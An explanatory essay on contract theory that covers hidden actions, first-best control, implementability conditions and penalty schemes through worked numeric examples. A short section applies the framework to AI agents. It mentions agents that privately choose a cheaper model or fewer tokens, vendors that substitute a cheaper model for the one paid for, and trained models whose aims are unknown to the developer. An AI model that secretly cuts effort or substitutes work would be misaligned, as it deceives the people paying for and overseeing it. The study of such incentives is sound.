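# Inferring hidden actions from outcomes, and when first-best control is possible

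## What is a hidden action, and what would first-best control be?

A principal-agent relationship exists when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, in some range of decisions. Ross gave a similar definition in one of the early economic papers on the subject, with employer and employee as a standard example. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), also includes a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how a principal should set rewards and penalties when the agent does or knows things that the principal cannot see.

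In an example from Holmström's 1979 paper *Moral hazard and observability*, on which much of the later theory builds, a factory owner pays a repairman to service a machine. The owner is the principal and the repairman is the agent. His action is how carefully he works. The outcome, which is what the owner cares about, is how long the machine runs before it breaks down. Careful work makes a long run more likely, but a well-serviced machine can still fail the next morning, and a neglected one can last for months. If the owner can't see him work, the action is hidden from her and she has to rely on signals, meaning anything she can observe whose probability depends on what he did. The running time is one signal, and a worn part that she later finds still in place is another. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties his pay to such signals, for example by giving him a set amount for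 every month without a breakdown.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work for which Holmström and Oliver Hart shared the prize, attributes the difficulty to the combination of conflicting interests and the principal's inability to observe the agent's actions perfectly. The owner could pay the repairman a flat fee if he took all the care she wanted regardless of his pay, and she could pay for careful work directly if she could watch everything he did. Moral hazard is the incentive problem that arises when their interests differ and she cannot watch him.

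A principal may know what the hidden action is. An owner who knows what care costs the repairman and what the contract pays him can work out what he will do, a point Holmström's lecture makes about the general model. But she cannot make his pay depend on what he does. The same limit can apply to signals. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) requires the outcome to be verifiable as well as observable, so that the parties can write an enforceable contract on it. If only the owner heard a rattle, it would tell her something, but she could hardly dock the repairman's pay for it if he denied it.

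"Control", in what follows, means getting the desired action chosen, whether by incentives or by enforcement.

### The model

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give the standard version in a compact form. The agent picks one of a finite number of actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal, so the expected reward of action i is

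Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ.

Before the agent acts, the principal commits herself to a contract, which here is a list of payments tⱼ, one for each outcome. She attaches payments to outcomes because she does not see actions. Under a given contract, action i brings the agent an expected payment of

Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ.

The agent's expected utility from action i is then Tᵢ − cᵢ, and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The payment cancels when the two are added, leaving Wᵢ = Rᵢ − cᵢ, which economists call the welfare, or surplus, of the action. So the contract affects the surplus through the action the agent chooses, and it also determines how the surplus is divided.

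*Contract Theory* (Carroll, 2021) describes the order of moves. The principal proposes a contract. The agent either rejects it and takes its outside option (whatever it could get elsewhere, worth u), or accepts and chooses an action. A random outcome follows, both sides see it, and the principal pays what she promised. Both sides know the costs, probabilities and rewards from the start, but only the agent knows which action it chose.

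A principal who wants action i has to respect two constraints. The participation constraint is that the agent must do at least as well as it would by walking away:

Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ u.

The incentive constraint is that the agent, having accepted, must not prefer some other action k:

Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ for every k.

An action is implementable if some contract makes the agent willing to choose it.

If the agent gets the same payment in every outcome, Tᵢ is the same for all actions and the incentive constraint reduces to cᵢ ≤ cₖ. The agent therefore takes the lowest-cost action. To get the agent to take a more costly one, the principal has to pay differently for different outcomes.

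Dütting and colleagues also assume that payments cannot be negative, which is a form of limited liability (a floor on what the agent can lose), and that one of the actions costs nothing. If the outside option is worth zero, the participation constraint then holds automatically, because an agent who accepts can always take the free action and end up no worse off. They further assume that both parties are risk-neutral, caring only about averages. In Holmström's 1979 model, the agent dislikes risk and values a payment t at u(t), where each extra unit of money adds less than the one before, so u(tⱼ) replaces tⱼ in the two constraints. Pay that varies with luck then costs the principal more, since she must compensate the agent for the risk as well as the work.

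### A running example

A small example in the survey by Dütting and colleagues can illustrate most of the theory. It has three actions and three possible rewards (0, 1 and 7).

| Action | Cost | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Expected reward | Expected reward less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

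The expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × 7 = 4 for action 2 and ⅙ × 1 + ⅚ × 7 = 6 for action 3. Action 1 could be the repairman not turning up, action 2 a quick service and action 3 a thorough one. The thorough service costs him one unit more than the quick one and raises the expected reward by two units, so it is worth having.

Whether the principal gets it depends on the contract. Suppose she pays 0, 1 and 3 for the rewards 0, 1 and 7, so better results earn more pay. The expected payment is 0 for action 1, 2 for action 2 and 8/3 for action 3. After subtracting its costs, the agent is left with 0, 1 and 2/3, so it chooses action 2. The principal's expected profit is then 4 − 2 = 2. Action 3 would cost the agent 1 more than action 2 but raise its expected pay by only 2/3, so the incentive constraint for action 3 fails by 1/3.

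### First-best, second-best and the forcing contract

If the principal can see the action and enforce the one she wants, the incentive constraint disappears, because the agent can't choose a different action unnoticed. Only the participation constraint remains. The first-best is the best result the principal can obtain under these conditions. Holmström's lecture likewise defines it as the solution when the incentive constraint can be dropped because any level of effort can be enforced at no cost.

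The principal uses a forcing contract, which pays the agreed amount if the agent took the required action and penalises anything else. In the running example, the principal pays 2 for action 3 and nothing for the other two. The agent gets 2 − 2 = 0 if it complies and 0 if it does nothing. By the usual convention, a tied agent chooses the action the principal prefers, and a payment slightly above 2 would remove the tie. The principal keeps 6 − 2 = 4.

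No contract can bring her more than that. The proof follows an argument of Carroll's. For any action the agent takes, the two parties' expected utilities add up to the welfare of that action. The highest welfare available is 4, and the agent will not accept an expected utility below 0, so the principal gets at most 4. This argument doesn't depend on what she observes, so the limit applies to contracts based on outcomes, logs or a complete recording of the work. The first-best in the example is therefore action 3, with a value of 4 to the principal. If the agent could earn 1 elsewhere, the principal would have to pay 3 instead of 2, and the first-best value would fall to 3 with the action unchanged.

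The second-best is the best the principal can obtain when the action is hidden and the incentive constraint applies again. It can equal the first-best in favourable cases but never exceed it. In the running example, the best contract on outcomes still gets the agent to choose action 3, but Dütting and colleagues put its value to the principal at 3.5, half a unit below the first-best. That half unit goes to the agent. First-best control therefore requires both that the agent choose the right action and that the principal pay no more for it than she would if she could observe it.

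When the agent dislikes risk, the first-best also has a characteristic form. With a risk-neutral principal, it pays the agent a fixed wage just high enough to cover the outside option and the cost of the required effort, and luck plays no part in the agent's pay. The Royal Swedish Academy's own illustration is car insurance. An insurer who could see every careless act might cover true accidents in full and refuse to cover the reckless ones, so that a careful driver would carry no risk at all. Real insurers cannot see this, and they leave the driver with a deductible. The repairman's case comes out similarly in the numbers of the 1979 paper. If the owner can observe his effort, he gets a flat wage of 1/4 and supplies effort of 1. If she cannot, his pay rises with the running time and his effort falls to 1/2. (Both figures hold for one fixed weighting of his interests against hers.)

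The first-best leaves out the cost of monitoring. Holmström (1979) writes that complete monitoring may be possible in simple situations, but that full observation is generally impossible or prohibitively costly. In the running example, if the principal had to pay 1 to watch the agent, the forcing contract would leave her with 3, and she would do better to pay by outcome without watching. The first-best measures how much the principal loses because the action is hidden, but falling short of it is not necessarily a mistake.

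### Hidden action and hidden type

So far the principal has known everything about the agent except what it does, but often she does not know what kind of agent she has either. Carroll divides the incentive problems that come from unequal information into hidden actions and hidden information. A fact about the agent that the principal does not know, such as its ability or aims, is a hidden type. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish hidden types from hidden actions by timing. The agent knows its type before the principal delegates the task, and takes the hidden action afterwards. Economists usually call the problem with hidden types adverse selection, and the classic case is a used car whose seller knows it is defective.

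For the factory owner, the repairman's skill is a hidden type and his care on the day is a hidden action. Pay that depends on the running time can make a competent repairman careful but can't improve an incompetent one's skill, so she also needs a way to tell them apart before hiring, such as a trial job. Skill and care are harder to distinguish from evidence than in theory, because an early breakdown fits carelessness and incompetence about equally well. The basic model in Holmström's lecture avoids this difficulty by assuming that the two sides are equally informed when they sign, so the problem is one of moral hazard alone.

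### Who the agent is when AI is involved

The agent need not be a person. It can be a model in training, with the developer as principal and the training reward in place of pay. It can be a deployed agent doing a task for a user. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study one that privately chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) to use, while the principal sees only the quality of the result. It can also be a company selling model output, which may be tempted to substitute a cheaper model for the one its customer believes she is paying for. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Saig and colleagues on that problem, and itself studies several agents with a joint result, where one language model bears the cost of gathering information that mostly helps a teammate. The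 principal may be a machine too, as in the systems that Rauba and colleagues discuss, where a supervising model assigns subtasks to others. These cases differ in how well the word "incentive" applies. We can assume that a company responds to payment, but whether a software agent responds to a contract has to be tested. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes this a design condition: a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, can respond to the contract's terms.

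## When do outcomes reveal what the agent did?

A principal who sees only the outcome can reason backwards from it to the action likely to have produced it. To do this, she needs the probabilities qᵢⱼ and a starting belief about what the agent does. She can also reason forwards from the contract to the action she would choose in the agent's place, and may reach a different answer about the same job. For this she needs to know the agent's costs and aims.

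### Reasoning back from the outcome

In the running example only action 1 can produce a reward of 0, so that reward proves that the repairman never turned up. Rewards of 1 and 7 rule out action 1 but fit both the quick service (action 2) and the thorough one (action 3). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the odds between them after outcome j:

odds of action 3 against action 2 = prior odds × q₃ⱼ / q₂ⱼ.

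The fraction is the likelihood ratio, the outcome's probability under action 3 divided by its probability under action 2. It is (5/6) / (1/2) = 5/3 for a reward of 7 and (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 for a reward of 1. An owner who starts with even odds should put the probability of a thorough service at 5/8 after a reward of 7 and at 1/4 after a reward of 1. If she always bets on the likelier action, she will be wrong one time in three.

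What she should conclude depends on her starting belief as well as the outcome. If she thinks the repairman is thorough nine times in ten, a reward of 1 lowers the odds that he was thorough from 9:1 to 3:1, so she should still think he probably did the job properly. A reward of 0 proves that he wasn't thorough only if thorough work never ends in a reward of 0. If that happened even once in a thousand jobs, a reward of 0 would be strong evidence but not proof.

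Hart and Holmström (1986) point out in *The Theory of Contracts* that a better outcome isn't always better evidence of effort. Suppose a lazy worker produces 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and hard work always adds one unit. Then 2 units are four times as likely from a hard worker as from a lazy one, but 3 units are four times as likely from a lazy one. If the worker was equally likely to be hard-working or lazy to begin with, the probability of hard work is 4/5 after 2 units and only 1/5 after 3.

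### Predicting the action from the contract

Now suppose the owner pays 3.6 for a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. The repairman can expect 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 from a quick service, 3 − 2 = 1 from a thorough one and 0 from staying at home. If the owner knows his costs and that he cares only about pay and effort, she knows before she sees the reward that he will choose the thorough service. A reward of 1 should not change her mind. If she had started from even odds, she would conclude from that reward that a quick service was three times as likely as a thorough one, but she should not start from even odds because she already knows which service he chose.

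She must still withhold his pay when the reward is 1. If she paid him 3.6 then too, reasoning that he had obviously been unlucky, he could expect 2.6 from a quick service and 1.6 from a thorough one, so he would do the quick one. Here she uses the signal to create the incentive and learns nothing about the action from it.

Holmström reads his 1979 pay formula as a rule that sets bonuses and penalties in proportion to how strongly the outcome suggests that the agent did not take the expected action. He concedes in a note that this reading is "not quite accurate", because the principal knows from the contract what a rational agent will do, but he thinks it matches how people reason in practice.

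The mathematics supports both halves of that remark. Hart and Holmström take a risk-averse agent who can work hard or be lazy, and write the best pay s for each outcome in terms of an imaginary belief. Let γ be a prior probability of hard work and γ′ the probability after Bayes' rule. Then

1/u′(s) = λ + μ (γ′ − γ) / (γ′(1 − γ)),

where u′(s) is the value to the agent of one more unit of money, and λ and μ are positive constants that come from the participation and incentive constraints. The left side rises with s, so pay goes up when the outcome would raise a belief in hard work and down when it would lower it. With γ = 1/2, and with actions 2 and 3 as the only choices, the fraction is 2/5 for a reward of 7 and −2 for a reward of 1. Any other γ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same two numbers, because the fraction always reduces to one minus a likelihood ratio. So the contract looks as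 if the principal were updating a belief, but it doesn't depend on which belief she starts with.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, draw the same contrast with problems of learning a fact of nature. Those problems usually start from a prior over the facts, and changing what the observer can see doesn't change the facts. There is no such prior over an agent's action, and the agent adjusts it to what the principal will be able to see.

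Their construction also shows that a signal can be very useful to a principal without revealing much about the agent's action. Suppose the owner sees a gauge instead of the reward. It always reads "good" after a thorough service and reads "good" half the time after a quick one. If the two services are equally likely beforehand, a good reading raises the probability of a thorough one to 2/3, only slightly above the 5/8 from a reward of 7. But suppose she pays the repairman 2 if he does a service and the gauge reads "good", and nothing otherwise. He then gets 0 from every action, chooses the thorough service by the usual tie-breaking rule, and leaves her the full first-best value of 4. The gauge works because a thorough service costs twice as much as a quick one and also doubles the chance of a good reading, so a payment that just covers the thorough service leaves him nothing to gain from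 the quick one. A gauge that read "good" 80% of the time after a thorough service and 40% after a quick one would work equally well, with a payment of 2.5.

### When the principal does not know the agent's aims

Forward reasoning depends on what the principal knows about the agent. Under the contract from the previous section, which pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three rewards, the repairman chooses the quick service. If a thorough service cost him 1.5 instead of 2, he would choose it, because he would get 8/3 − 1.5 = 7/6 from it and only 1 from the quick one. An owner who thinks the two costs are equally likely can't predict which service he will choose, so even odds between the two are now her actual belief. A reward of 7 raises her probability that the service was thorough to 5/8. Her probability that he is the low-cost type also rises to 5/8, because under this contract he is thorough exactly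 when his cost is low.

A mistake about the agent's aims does more damage than a mistake about his costs. Suppose a rival firm has privately promised the repairman 2 units if the machine fails at once. He now gets 2 by staying at home, more than he would get from either service, so he stays at home, and the owner, who predicted a quick service, gets a reward of 0. Her calculation was correct for an agent with different aims. A developer who does not know a trained model's aims would be in the same position.

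The principal could try different contracts and watch the results, but this can be slow. Dütting and colleagues report bounds by Zhu and others for a principal who posts a new contract in each of S rounds. Her shortfall is the difference between her total profit and what the best single contract would have earned. If she considers all contracts with payments between 0 and 1, this shortfall must in the worst case grow at least as fast as S^(1−1/(m+2)), where m is the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, halving the average shortfall per round can then take about 4,000 times as many rounds. If she considers only contracts that pay a fixed share of the reward, and compares herself with the best of those, about eight times as many rounds are enough. The slow rate can occur even when she faces the same agent in every round, though the worst case requires an agent with very many possible actions.

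### Which actions can a contract induce?

Even a principal who knows the agent perfectly may find that no contract induces the action she wants. The exact condition goes back to Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*. An action is implementable unless some mixture of the other actions gives the same signal probabilities at a lower average cost. In symbols, action i fails if there are weights γₖ ≥ 0 on the other actions, adding up to 1, such that

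Σₖ γₖ qₖⱼ = qᵢⱼ for every signal j, and Σₖ γₖ cₖ < cᵢ.

If such a mixture exists, no contract can get the agent to choose action i. The mixture produces every signal with the same probability as action i, so it gives the agent the same expected payment under any contract. Its average cost is lower, so its average utility is higher than Tᵢ − cᵢ, the utility from action i. At least one action in the mixture must give at least this average utility, so the agent can do better than action i by taking that action, without randomising.

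The converse is more surprising, because it means that nothing else can go wrong. The incentive constraints are linear inequalities in the payments:

Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) tⱼ ≥ cᵢ − cₖ for every other action k.

By a standard theorem, if such a system has no solution, there are non-negative multipliers λₖ such that multiplying each inequality by its λₖ and adding the results cancels the payments on the left and leaves a positive number on the right. That is, Σₖ λₖ(qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) = 0 for every j, and Σₖ λₖ(cᵢ − cₖ) > 0. Dividing the multipliers by their sum turns them into weights γₖ, and the two statements become the two parts of the condition. So if no contract works, some mixture of other actions must imitate action i at a lower cost. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) proves the same result using linear programming.

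The condition does not depend on the rewards. A floor on payments doesn't affect it either, because the principal can add the same amount to every payment without changing how the actions compare. Risk aversion also doesn't affect it, provided that the principal can make the agent's utility from pay as high as she likes.

An action is therefore implementable whenever it makes some signal strictly more likely than every other action does, because a large enough payment for that signal will outweigh any difference in cost. All three actions in the running example meet this condition. To get the quick service, the owner could pay 3 when the reward is 1 and nothing when it is 7.

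For a case that fails, suppose an inspector will check one of the machine's two bolts at random. The repairman can leave both loose (A), tighten one (B) or tighten both (C). Most of the work is reaching the bolts, so tightening the second one adds little effort.

| Action | Cost | Chance of finding a loose bolt | Chance of finding a tight bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
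| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A coin toss between A and C gives the inspector the same chance of finding a tight bolt as B, but costs the repairman 1.5 on average instead of 2. No contract can therefore get him to choose B. Let d be the extra pay for a tight bolt. He prefers B to A only if d/2 ≥ 2, so d must be at least 4. He prefers B to C only if d/2 − 2 ≥ d − 3, so d must be at most 2. He tightens neither bolt when d is below 3 and both when it is above 3.

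A second inspection would change this. If two inspectors each independently pick a bolt at random, they can disagree only if the repairman tightened exactly one. They disagree half the time under B and never under A or C, so the owner could get B by paying 5 for a disagreement. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) makes the general point for tasks with many items whose results are independent given the action. A mixture of actions usually makes the results correlated, so it can't reproduce the independent results of a single action, and an action is therefore "almost always" implementable.

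The condition is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't limit the size of the payments. In the single-inspector case, suppose that B, and only B, leaves a telltale mark once in a thousand jobs. B is now implementable, but if the owner pays 0 for a loose bolt and 3 for a tight one, she has to promise about 500 for the mark. The repairman's expected pay would still be only 2, but he has to believe that she would pay the 500.

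Restrictions on the contract make the test harder to pass. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that if pay must never fall as the outcome improves, the principal cannot induce an action when some mixture of other actions costs the agent less and is at least as likely to reach any given outcome level. The mixture does not have to match the action's outcomes exactly. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) extends the original condition to agents who privately know how costly effort is for them. The principal then wants a rule that assigns an action to each type of agent, and cannot implement it if some weighted combination of types and actions gives the same outcomes at a lower combined cost.

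### Can imitation block the first-best?

The repairman's coin toss matters only if the owner wants exactly one bolt tightened. Suppose the machine is worth 5 to her with one or both bolts tight and nothing with both loose, and she learns its value only years after she has paid him. The surplus is 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so B is the first-best, but she can't get it. The best she can do is pay 3 for a tight bolt, which gets her C and leaves her with 2.

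This could not happen if the inspection recorded everything she cared about and the repairman were risk-neutral. Suppose a tight bolt in the inspection is worth v to her and a loose one is worth nothing. The surplus is then 0 for A, v/2 − 2 for B and v − 3 for C. The average surplus of A and C is v/2 − 1.5, which is higher than B's, so at least one of them is better than B whatever v is. In general, if the principal's reward depends only on the signal, a mixture that imitates an action at a lower cost brings her the same expected reward. Some action in the mixture must then have a higher surplus than the imitated action, so the imitated action isn't first-best.

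This can also be proved directly. Suppose the principal pays the agent the full measured value, tⱼ = rⱼ. The agent's utility from action i is then Rᵢ − cᵢ, the whole surplus, so it chooses the action with the highest surplus. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, calls this the "sell-the-firm" contract, since the agent in effect buys the business from the principal. The principal keeps part of the surplus only if she can charge a fixed price for the business, but this doesn't affect whether she can obtain the action.

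The argument fails when the agent is risk-averse, as one of Sekiguchi's examples shows. An agent can choose low, medium or high effort, which give a good signal with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The principal earns 5 from a good signal and nothing from a bad one, so her revenue depends only on the signal. The agent's utility from pay w is √w, and its disutility from the three effort levels is 0, 1 and μ, where μ is more than 1. Compensating it for a disutility of c therefore takes a payment of c². If the principal could see effort, she would earn 0.5 from low effort, 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from medium and 4.5 − μ² from high, so medium effort is the first-best whenever μ is above √3. But an even mixture of low and high effort gives the same signal probabilities as medium effort, with an average disutility of μ/2. If μ is below 2, this is less than the disutility of medium effort, so no contract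 induces medium effort.

At μ = 1.8, for instance, high effort would bring the principal only 1.26, so she prefers medium effort to either alternative. Mixing the two alternatives costs the agent 0.9 on average, so it always has a better option than medium effort. Their preferences differ because the principal measures cost in money and the agent in utility, and the money needed to compensate the agent rises faster than the utility cost.

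### Sekiguchi's condition

Sekiguchi's alternative condition replaces the search for an imitating mixture with a maximisation problem. Let m stand for any mixture of actions, including a single action, and let c(m) be its average cost. Action i is implementable if and only if one can find a function g of mixtures and a strictly increasing function h such that action i maximises

g(m) − h(c(m))

over all mixtures, where g must give the same value to action i and to any mixture that has the same signal probabilities.

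To prove the first direction, suppose some contract implements action i. Let g be the expected utility of the pay and let h(c) = c. The expression is then the agent's utility, which action i maximises. For the converse, suppose action i maximises the expression. A mixture with the same outcome distribution and a lower c would have the same g and a lower h, so action i would not be the maximum. Hence no such mixture exists, and action i is implementable by Hermalin and Katz's condition.

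This lets a principal test whether the first-best action is implementable without working out which signal distributions are mixtures of others, though Sekiguchi notes that it adds little mathematically. The principal can take g to be her expected revenue and h(c) to be the money needed to compensate the agent for a utility cost of c. The expression is then her first-best profit, extended to the case where she could order the agent to randomise and pay it a fixed wage. If the first-best action is still the best choice in that wider problem, it is implementable. At μ = 1.8 medium effort fails the test, because ordering the even mixture would earn her 2.5 − 0.9² = 1.69 instead of 1.5. Sekiguchi also sets h(c) = c and finds that any action that would be first-best for a risk-neutral agent is implementable for a risk-averse one too.

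These tests are sufficient, but an action that fails them may still be implementable. When a good signal brings in revenue of 5, the randomising test gives exactly the right answer for medium effort, which passes when μ is at least 2. When a good signal brings in 10, medium effort is first-best if μ is at least √5 (about 2.24), and a contract can induce it throughout that range. However, medium effort passes the test only when μ is at least 3.

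Whether the first-best action is implementable matters most when the principal can see the action but can't prove it to a court. In one case Hermalin and Katz studied, she signs a contract based on the signal, watches what the agent does, and then offers to replace the contract before the signal arrives. She can offer a fixed wage worth exactly as much to the agent as its risky pay. The agent accepts. Because it ends up as well off as under the original contract whatever action it took, its choice of action doesn't change. But she no longer pays it to bear risk, so any implementable action costs her only what it would in the first-best. She has to see the action, because an agent that could count on the same safe wage after any action would choose the least burdensome one. Sekiguchi reports that if the agent makes the new offer instead, the parties reach the first-best even when no contract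 on the signal alone could have induced the action.

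## Under what conditions can the first-best be reached?

A principal may be able to implement an action but have to pay more for it than if she could observe it. Holmström's lecture lists three cases in which a contract can still achieve the first-best: the outcome involves no uncertainty, the agent is risk-neutral, or some outcomes can occur only if the agent shirked. Other work adds extreme penalties, renegotiation, and an agent who does not mind the task.

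### Seeing the action, or working it out

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, write that a principal could perfectly control an agent with different aims if the agent had no private information. They assume that a court enforces the contract and penalises whoever breaks it.

The penalty matters even when the principal sees everything the agent does. Chen, Chen and Rietzke (2019) point out in *Simple Contracts under Observable and Hidden Actions* that a forcing contract is sure to give the first-best only if she can punish a disobedient agent enough to leave him no better off than if he had turned the job down. Suppose the law guarantees the repairman in the running example 1.5 once the owner hires him, whatever he does. He can then collect 1.5 for staying at home, so she has to pay him 3.5 for the thorough service, which costs him 2, and she keeps 2.5 instead of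 4.

Chen and colleagues prove that if a severe enough punishment is available, a principal who can see only part of the action loses nothing by forcing that part and tying pay only to outcomes for the rest. For example, an employer who can see an employee's hours but not his concentration can require the hours and base pay on results alone, rather than on a formula that combines the two.

The principal can also reach the first-best without seeing the action if output depends only on effort. Let e* be the effort she wants, c(e*) the agent's disutility from it, and U the utility the agent could get elsewhere. She pays the wage w that solves u(w) = U + c(e*) if output reaches the level that e* produces, and nothing otherwise. The agent then loses the whole wage if he puts in any less effort than e*.

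Luck does no harm either, as long as both sides can measure it afterwards. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, prove this for an output x that depends on the action and on a random state θ, such as the weather. Take any contract that uses the action, and let x*(θ) and s*(θ) be the output and the pay that result from it in each state. Replace it with one that pays

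s*(θ) + x − x*(θ).

The principal now keeps x*(θ) − s*(θ), which the agent can't affect, and the agent bears all of any shortfall and keeps all of any excess. The agent gets the same payoff as before if it acts the same way, and if it prefers to act differently, it gains while the principal loses nothing. A principal who has a record of the output and the weather therefore gains nothing by also watching the agent work.

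The output must include everything the principal cares about. If the repairman can get the same running time by bypassing a safety switch, a contract based on running time will not stop him, even if his actions determine running time exactly.

### Outcomes that only shirking can produce

Even when the principal can't measure luck, a single outcome may prove that the agent disobeyed. In a note to Holmström's 1979 paper, output is effort plus a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an agent who supplies effort a produces something between a and a + 1. This is called shifting support, because changing the effort changes which outcomes are possible. If the principal wants effort a*, output below a* can come only from an agent who supplied less. She pays the first-best wage for any output of at least a* and much less otherwise.

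An agent who falls short by d ends up below a* exactly when the random part is less than d, so the principal catches it with probability d. How large does the penalty have to be? Let a* be 1 and let effort a cost the agent a²/2 units of utility. Cutting effort by d saves

1/2 − (1 − d)²/2 = d − d²/2,

and a penalty of P units of utility costs it dP on average. With P = 1 the agent loses d²/2 by shirking, whatever d is. A penalty of one unit therefore deters every amount of shirking, from the slightest to the complete. In general, when extra effort gets steadily more costly, the penalty only has to match the marginal cost of effort at a*. An agent who complies never suffers it and bears no risk, so the principal gets exactly the first-best.

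Whether the first-best can be reached depends on how quickly the chance of detection rises as the agent falls short. Suppose the random part lies between 0 and 1 but values near 0 are rare, with a density of 2z at the value z. An agent who falls short by d then ends up below the cutoff a* with probability d², compared with d under a uniform distribution. A shortfall of 0.01 goes unnoticed 9,999 times in 10,000, and no finite penalty at that cutoff deters small enough shortfalls. With a penalty of P, the agent does best to fall short by 1/(1 + 2P), which is a third for a penalty of 1 and about 1% for a penalty of 50.

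The impossible outcomes also have to reveal every alternative action that might tempt the agent. In the running example, a reward of 0 can show that the repairman stayed at home, but not that he did the quick service.

A monitoring device can supply the shifting support that the output lacks. Harris and Raviv studied monitors that detect any shirking with positive probability, whatever the state of nature. These monitors let the principal come as close as she likes to the first-best, which makes them nearly as good as seeing the action. Holmström (1979) finds them of limited interest for that reason.

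### Selling the project to the agent

A risk-neutral agent doesn't mind bearing all the risk, so the principal can let it keep the whole reward in return for a fixed fee. In the running example, she charges a fee of 4.

| Action | Expected reward | Fee | Cost | Left for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The repairman is indifferent between the thorough service and turning the job down, and the usual tie-breaking rule has him choose the thorough service. The owner gets her full first-best value of 4 with certainty. The fee equals the surplus of the best action minus what the agent could earn elsewhere. To set it, she needs to know that surplus but not the probability of each outcome. He refuses if she asks for 5 and keeps 1 if she asks for 3.

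Monitoring has no value in this case. Harris and Raviv prove this by taking any contract, even one that uses a perfect record of the action, and calculating what the principal keeps on average. She then sells the project to the agent for that amount. She is no worse off, because she gets the same average without the risk. The agent is no worse off either, because it is risk-neutral and can earn the same average pay by repeating its old action.

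Such a contract works only if the agent can pay. After a thorough service, there is a one-in-six chance that the reward is only 1, in which case the repairman loses 3 on the deal, on top of the 2 units the work cost him. Dütting and colleagues exclude these contracts by requiring payments to the agent to be non-negative, partly because this "rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions".

But the owner doesn't have to sell the whole project. Suppose she pays the repairman 2.5 when the reward is 7 and nothing when it is 0, and charges him 0.5 when it is 1. His expected pay is (5 × 2.5 − 0.5)/6 = 2 for the thorough service and (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1 for the quick one. Each amount just covers the cost of that service, so he is again willing to do the thorough one and she again gets 4. He now needs savings of only 0.5 instead of 3. If his savings L are less than 0.5, the most she can get is 3.5 + L.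 The first-best can therefore require much less wealth than a sale does.

A sale also fails if the agent dislikes risk. Suppose the repairman weighs each unit of money lost twice as heavily as a unit gained. With a fee of F between 1 and 7, the thorough service is worth

(5/6)(7 − F) − (1/6) × 2(F − 1) − 2

to him. This is zero at F = 25/7, so he will pay at most about 3.57. If the owner could see his work, she would pay him a flat 2 and keep 4. The missing 0.43 is what it costs her to have him carry the risk.

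Harris and Raviv find that monitoring can bring gains unless the agent is risk-neutral or both sides can see the random part of the outcome. Their best monitoring contract has a familiar form. If the monitor's report is acceptable, the principal pays the agent from a schedule agreed in advance. Otherwise the agent gets a fixed, less attractive payment, for example because the principal dismisses it. Harris and Raviv assume that pay varies smoothly with output. If pay can jump at a cutoff, shifting support is a third exception, because the principal can then reach the first-best with a risk-averse agent without monitoring.

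### Extreme penalties for very low output

In many settings, every outcome is possible at every level of effort. Holmström's 1979 paper proves that the principal then can't reach the first-best if the probabilities of outcomes change smoothly with effort and the agent dislikes both risk and effort. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999) gives conditions under which she can still come as close to it as she likes with a contract on observable outcomes. James Mirrlees found the scheme that does this in 1974.

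Let output be effort plus normally distributed noise. The principal pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff k, in which case the agent loses P units of utility. Write F for the probability that the noise falls below a given level and f for its density. An agent who supplies effort a then suffers the penalty with probability F(k − a), and a little more effort lowers this probability at the rate f(k − a). The agent will choose a* if the penalty avoided by a little more effort just matches the cost of that effort, c′(a*):

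P × f(k − a*) = c′(a*), so P = c′(a*) / f(k − a*).

The average penalty for an agent who complies is therefore

P × F(k − a*) = c′(a*) × F(k − a*) / f(k − a*).

The agent doesn't gain from large departures from a* either. While effort is above the cutoff, each further cut raises the chance of the penalty by more than the last, and an agent whose effort is below the cutoff suffers the penalty more than half the time. So the scheme costs the principal only the wage increase that compensates the agent for the average penalty. The table shows how the average penalty changes with the cutoff when the noise has a variance of 1 and the marginal cost of effort is 1.

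| Cutoff, in standard deviations below normal output | Chance that a compliant agent suffers the penalty | Size of the penalty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 7,500 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 165 million | 0.16 |

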